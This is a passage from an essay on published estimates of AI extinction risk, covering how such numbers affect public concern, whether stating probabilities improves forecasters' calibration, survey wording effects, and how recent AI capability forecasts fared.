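Critics of p(doom) often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called such narratives "not constructive". Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale in the two experiments that used that scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the seriousness of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale,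 but the difference was only borderline significant after correction for multiple tests, and the next experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce it.

The risk of extinction seems to move people less than other concerns about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups held that July and August, recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then describing the break-in at Hugging Face, and then turning to future catastrophe. Focus groups are weaker evidence than randomised experiments. Both projects also measured persuasion, and a persuasive message can leave its audience badly informed.

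Kestin and Soares asked for probabilities before and after the Harvard event, where Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections from Kestin. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and people also became more confident. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

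The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question again in a room full of worried people. The speaker was also one of the two researchers. Kestin and Soares regard the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but it could equally have come from spending an hour mostly on one side's case. None of the four studies randomly varied whether the same warning came with a percentage, so they can't show whether "10%" informs people any better than "a serious risk" does.

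There is the least evidence on what happens to people's credibility when the catastrophe they warned about doesn't occur. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, a critic argues that developers have trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the "supposed threshold of danger", and that such models are now available to everyone. This counts against anyone who predicted disaster at that level, but not against someone who proposed the threshold only as the point where extra precautions should begin.

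Stated probabilities would let an audience work out how much credibility a forecaster should lose for a false alarm. One year without a disaster is almost no evidence against Hubinger's 10% for the decade. But if someone gave each of 20 new models a 10% chance of causing a disaster and none did, that outcome would be about 8 times as likely under a forecast of 0.1% for each model. Whether the public would treat these two records differently is unknown. In the experiments with witnesses, confident people lost more credibility than hesitant people when they turned out to be wrong. This suggests that "10%" is a safer warning than "AI will kill us", though a headline writer can easily turn the first into the second.

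## Whether stating confidence levels improves calibration

Defenders of numerical forecasts often say that stating probabilities improves a forecaster's calibration, but the practice can include up to three things. The forecaster writes down a number, later learns how well it scored, and becomes known to others for having given it. A private questionnaire with no follow-up involves only the first. A forecasting tournament adds scores. A p(doom) quoted in a newspaper is publicly tied to a named person but is usually never scored.

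### Writing down a number

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs plan, an invasion of Cuba by exiles, about a 30% chance of working. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean good odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, where they measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when such phrases replace numbers. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics as if each forecaster had chosen from a short list of expressions. Accuracy consistently fell, even with the expressions that intelligence analysts are supposed to use.

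Replacing numerical forecasts with broad categories loses little accuracy for most probabilities. With seven equal categories, and beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding every forecast to the midpoint of its category adds (1/7)²/12, or 0.0017, to the average Brier penalty. The loss is greater near zero. Someone who believes 0.1% falls into the lowest category, whose midpoint is 7%, and her expected logarithmic penalty rises almost tenfold. Someone who believes 10% falls into the same category, so if both people said "very unlikely", a listener would miss most of their disagreement.

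Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded off the numbers that tournament forecasters had already given. Their result shows that those numbers contained information, but not that asking people for a number improves their judgment.

Asking people to state their confidence as a number can make their calibration worse. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. When they had to act on someone else's assessment, numbers made them less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But when they estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate.

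A form that asks for a percentage can give an overconfident forecaster a worse score than a form with a few verbal options, because it lets him express more extreme confidence. Suppose an official is right 60% of the time when he feels sure of something. If he ticks "likely" on the verbal form, which the scorer counts as 70%, his overconfidence adds 0.01 to his Brier score, where lower is better. If he writes 95% on the percentage form, it adds 0.12.

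Both studies could be right if practised forecasters' fine distinctions carry information and other people's mostly add noise. Nobody has scored anyone's extinction estimates, so it is unclear whether the people who publish them are more like practised forecasters or like everyone else.

### Training and scores

The best evidence that people can learn calibration comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams that competed in forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, reports on its first two years. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability, which taught them to start from base rates and average several estimates. It also assigned some to work in teams. The training and the teamwork both improved calibration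 and discrimination. The top 2% of forecasters, whom the project put into elite teams, did better still, but they were selected for their performance rather than at random.

A training course that took less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group over four years of tournaments, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). A 10% improvement would lower a forecaster's score from 0.20 to 0.18. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues studied thousands of forecasters predicting hundreds of events over three years. The forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy throughout. They were overconfident by about 3%, mostly in their most confident forecasts, and training reduced this overconfidence.

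Even less training may help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials. This makes the earlier finding about officials and numbers less discouraging, since those who did worse with numbers had no training.

These experiments provide more evidence about training than about scoring. In the Good Judgment Project, the untrained volunteers also gave numbers and received scores, so comparing them with the trained volunteers doesn't reveal the effect of scoring. People who practised more were more accurate, but they chose how much to practise, and those who were doing well may have been more eager to continue. The experiments also didn't vary whether forecasters' names appeared next to their forecasts, so they can't show whether publicity makes people more careful or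 more stubborn.

Tournaments might also make people's opinions less extreme. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes studied this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018). They start from slogans such as the claim that Donald Trump will either cause a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers. In theory, people who have to turn such a slogan into probabilities and then see how accurate they were have a reason to follow the facts, so opposing camps should converge. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, takes the paper to suggest that regular forecasters may become better people.

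A moderate opinion is not necessarily well calibrated. On trade, the truth probably lies between ruin and rescue, but a middle estimate of extinction risk can be far off. An estimate of 10% lies between LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty, yet the correct figure could still be 0.1% or 90%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the two camps spent months stating and defending probabilities and ended about as far apart as they began.

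### What AI-risk forecasters lack

The philosopher Steven Bland (2025), in *Intellectual Humility and Humbling*, lists five features of "humbling environments", where people learn that they are wrong, and gives forecasting tournaments as a prime example. In such environments, people do things that others can evaluate, receive usable feedback, meet similar problems repeatedly, and have incentives to pursue the truth, and others forgive their mistakes without excusing everything.

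An extinction forecast with a date meets the condition of evaluation, but not those of feedback and repetition. Forecasters would learn the outcome decades later or never, and humanity can go extinct only once. The incentives are also doubtful, because striking numbers attract attention.

Repetition matters because small samples hide large errors. A forecaster who says 90% but is right only 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten questions right, and she would probably conclude that she is well calibrated. Over 100 questions, her chance of getting at least 90 right is below 1%. A tournament forecaster can answer that many questions in a year or two, but a hundred relevant questions may not exist for someone who studies only catastrophe.

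In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) put about 30 questions to readers. Half were yes-or-no questions that called for a probability, and the rest called for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. To give them feedback, he promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 with their forecasts and how they were holding up. He kept answers anonymous unless participants chose otherwise. Most of the questions are about AI's abilities and the companies that build it, so even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence about extinction.

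### How wording moves the answers

AI researchers have given probabilities in surveys by the research group AI Impacts since 2016. In the first survey, half the questions about dates asked for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and half asked for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two wordings describe the same belief, so someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening by 2050 should answer "2050" to one question and "50%" to the other. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the wording affected the answers to every prediction question in that survey. It adds that earlier research gives no clear guidance on which wording leads to better forecasts.

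*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that randomly assigned researchers different wordings of a question, so that differences between the groups' answers would mostly reflect the wording. One group estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Another group estimated the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI causes the same outcomes, and their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Each researcher saw only one wording, so none contradicted themselves, but as a group they gave the narrower possibility a higher probability, presumably because mentioning a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

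A larger gap concerns dates. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when asked when every *occupation* could be automated, they answered 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The definitions differ in detail, but the people who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is 56 years. A reporter could accurately quote this survey to support either an alarming or a calming headline.

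By 2024 the median answer to the general extinction question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. If many people answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median can double when a few of them switch from one to the other, even if the group's opinion barely changes. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied, and its authors think it underrepresents people at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less.

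Forecasting organisations also have wording problems. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks experts and superforecasters about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario. A commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities, and the institute corrected the report. An expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose the scenario could give the scenario itself any probability.

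### How recent AI forecasts turned out

In a survey by the website AI Digest at the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would be a year later. They were not typical of the public. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this leading to something extremely bad, such as extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

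| Measure | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
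| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tests may explain some of that overestimate, since The Decoder reports that OpenAI later found them in at least 59% of the 138 problems it audited. The forecasters made their largest errors outside the benchmarks, predicting about half of the companies' actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern.

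People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to trust one group's long-term view over the other's.

Survey respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels and abolished the fourth category, persuasion. The average Brier penalty for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, but the 30% for weapons fits the pattern of expecting too little.

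### Missing a median

LEAP's panelists made a more conspicuous error. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. When the benchmark appeared, the best model had solved none of these problems, according to *LiveCodeBench Pro*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

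The score looks less dramatic as a count of problems. A commenter noted that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five and the forecast of 14% meant about two. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved two that no AI had solved before. Luck matters with so few problems, since a model with a 14% chance of solving each one would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the question counted the best result of any model.

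A missed median is weak evidence about calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's medians are too low half the time. Calibration depends on the rest of the range. On another LEAP question, the median expert gave a 25% chance that leading AI companies would be worth $21 million or more per employee in 2026. A single outcome above that limit would be unremarkable, but if outcomes exceed such limits much more than a quarter of the time over many questions, the ranges are too narrow or too low.

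The panel's median also doesn't show the range of opinion within the group. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, and the 33% score in early 2026 was consistent with their forecasts.

A run of medians that are all too low would be more worrying, but only if the questions are reasonably independent. Four of the five benchmark results in the AI Digest survey came in above the forecast. If each result independently had an even chance of landing above or below its forecast, at least four of the five would land on the same side 37.5% of the time. The real chance is higher because one unexpectedly good model can raise several scores at once.

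### Too little progress or too much

Most of the errors, though not all, have been underestimates. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI on all four benchmark questions. Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421 in the AI Digest survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, and she gave roughly a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15 hours. The best model could then manage about five hours, she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She writes in her blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March the forecast already seemed "clearly too conservative".

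That forecast may be impossible to score properly. It refers to METR's measurements, and METR said in May that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Fast progress can therefore undermine both the forecasts and the evidence about calibration.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace it predicted. So although AI forecasters commonly expect too little progress, not all of them do.

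Long-range forecasts haven't resolved yet, but people's revisions provide a clue about their calibration. In May 2022, the Metaculus community's date for the general AI question it was disputing with Yudkowsky was 2042. By July 2026, its dates were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general system. Whichever is the right comparison, the date moved at least nine years closer in about four years. The AI Impacts date for machines that outperform people at every task also moved closer, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that LEAP's panelists revised in the same direction. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, nine months apart, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose on a ten-level scale by 0.20 levels for experts and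 0.39 for superforecasters.

Someone who expects to revise her forecast upwards next year should revise it now, so a long series of revisions in one direction suggests that people are reacting too slowly. It doesn't prove this, because the news may have surprised them each time. It also doesn't show whether the latest dates are right. The two Metaculus questions are still open, so nobody can score the community's forecasts on them yet.

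In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found a way to detect poor calibration before any answers are known. One question asked how well the best AI will rank in a programming contest by 2027. People could have made sure their range contained the answer by giving 0% to 100%, but their ranges were so narrow and overlapped so little that at most half can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

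One question of this kind doesn't prove overconfidence, because well-calibrated people can be unlucky together. But Carlini found the same pattern on all his questions. If, on every question, at most half the ranges can contain the answer, the average person will be right at most half the time, despite claiming 90% confidence. He thinks people who expect AI to take everyone's job and people who think it is a fad are both overconfident in this way. Writing down numbers, anonymously and with plenty of time to think, had not made his respondents calibrated.

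### The case against invented numbers

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "When (Not) To Use Probabilities" argues that people should usually not invent a number and then calculate with it. His example was a talk about whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could destroy the world. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physicists' safety argument contained an error and, if it did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Yudkowsky accepted the reasoning that experts can be wrong but objected to the authority that the numbers gave it. He would have preferred a debate about a general rule banning experiments whose safety isn't absolutely certain, because that would bring more real cases to mind.

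The calculation shows why he was worried. Multiplying the two guesses gives one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, which is enough to justify a costly delay. If both guesses had been 1 in 10,000, which would have sounded just as reasonable, the result would have been 80 expected deaths.

Yudkowsky allowed that putting feelings into numbers can expose inconsistencies. The AI Impacts surveys support him, because nobody would have noticed that researchers gave one outcome a higher probability than a broader outcome that includes it if they had only said they were worried. His main claim was that someone who turns a feeling into "one in a thousand" shouldn't expect such things to happen one time in a thousand. The experiments with national security professionals support this for untrained people. The Good Judgment Project's results suggest that it isn't true of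 everyone. Its forecasters also started from feelings about unique events, and their probabilities matched how often the events happened to within about 3%, though they had scores to learn from. For extinction, Yudkowsky's warning is a good reason not to calculate with such numbers. It is a less persuasive reason not to state them, because a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also expresses a degree of confidence, and avoiding a number doesn't make that confidence any better founded.

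Published numbers can also affect other people's estimates. The AI Digest survey told its forecasters that the three AI companies' annualised revenue was $4.7 billion, a total that relied on an August figure for OpenAI. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters seem to have doubled or tripled the number they were given. Epoch AI estimates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains part of the error and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest. A published median for extinction could influence forecasters more, because they have no accounts or sales trends to compare it with. If three people privately believe 2%, 10% and 30%, and each moves halfway towards a published 10%, they will report 6%, 10% and 20%. This is the herding that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about. Survey organisers can reduce it by collecting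 private estimates before showing anyone the group's answer.

Anchoring may already be happening in public. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026, the month of Hubinger's estimate, that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He may have reached the figure on his own, since it is the low end of his older, undated range. But if he was anchored by Hubinger's estimate, a listener who treats the two as independent is counting the same estimate twice.

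Stating a number publicly can also make people reluctant to revise it. Someone whom journalists introduce as "the researcher who says 10%" would have to explain a change to 3%, so it's easier for her to interpret new evidence as consistent with 10%. Her admirers may adopt the figure too, out of respect for her. This is plausible, but Cotra and Lifland both revised forecasts they had made under their own names, and a public record made the revisions easy to see. Loyalty to a public statement also can't explain why anonymous researchers revise slowly. A forecaster reluctant to change her mind publicly could avoid some of the pressure by publishing, along with the number, the observations that would make her raise or lower it.

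### Calibrating a single estimate

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Whether someone's 10% for extinction counts as well calibrated can therefore depend on which other forecasts it is grouped with.

A hypothetical forecaster gives each of 40 events a 10% chance. Twenty are advances in AI, such as a model passing a difficult test, and six of them happen. The other twenty are disasters, such as a large power cut caused by hackers, and none happen. Overall, 15% of the events happen, so her estimates were slightly too low. Her estimates for advances were far too low, since 30% of them happened, while those for disasters seem to have been too high. Extinction from AI would require both an advance in AI and a disaster, so her estimate of it belongs to both groups. People will say her record shows that she underestimates or exaggerates this risk, depending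 on whether they already worry about AI.

Readers can still check whether an estimate is consistent over time, although a consistent estimate can be badly wrong. A 10% chance of extinction by 2036, spread evenly over the decade, should fall to about 5% in 2031 if nothing has happened by then. A forecaster who still gives 10% in 2031 must have received bad news in the meantime or expected most of the danger in the later years, and she should be able to say which.

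An estimate like Hinton's can be corrected only slowly by events. If he or a successor gave a 10% chance of human extinction in the coming decade in 2026, 2036 and 2046, and humanity survived all three decades, the forecasts would have implied a 73% chance of that outcome. Thirty years of survival would therefore favour the forecasts of someone who had said 0% each time over the 10% forecasts by less than 1.4 to 1.
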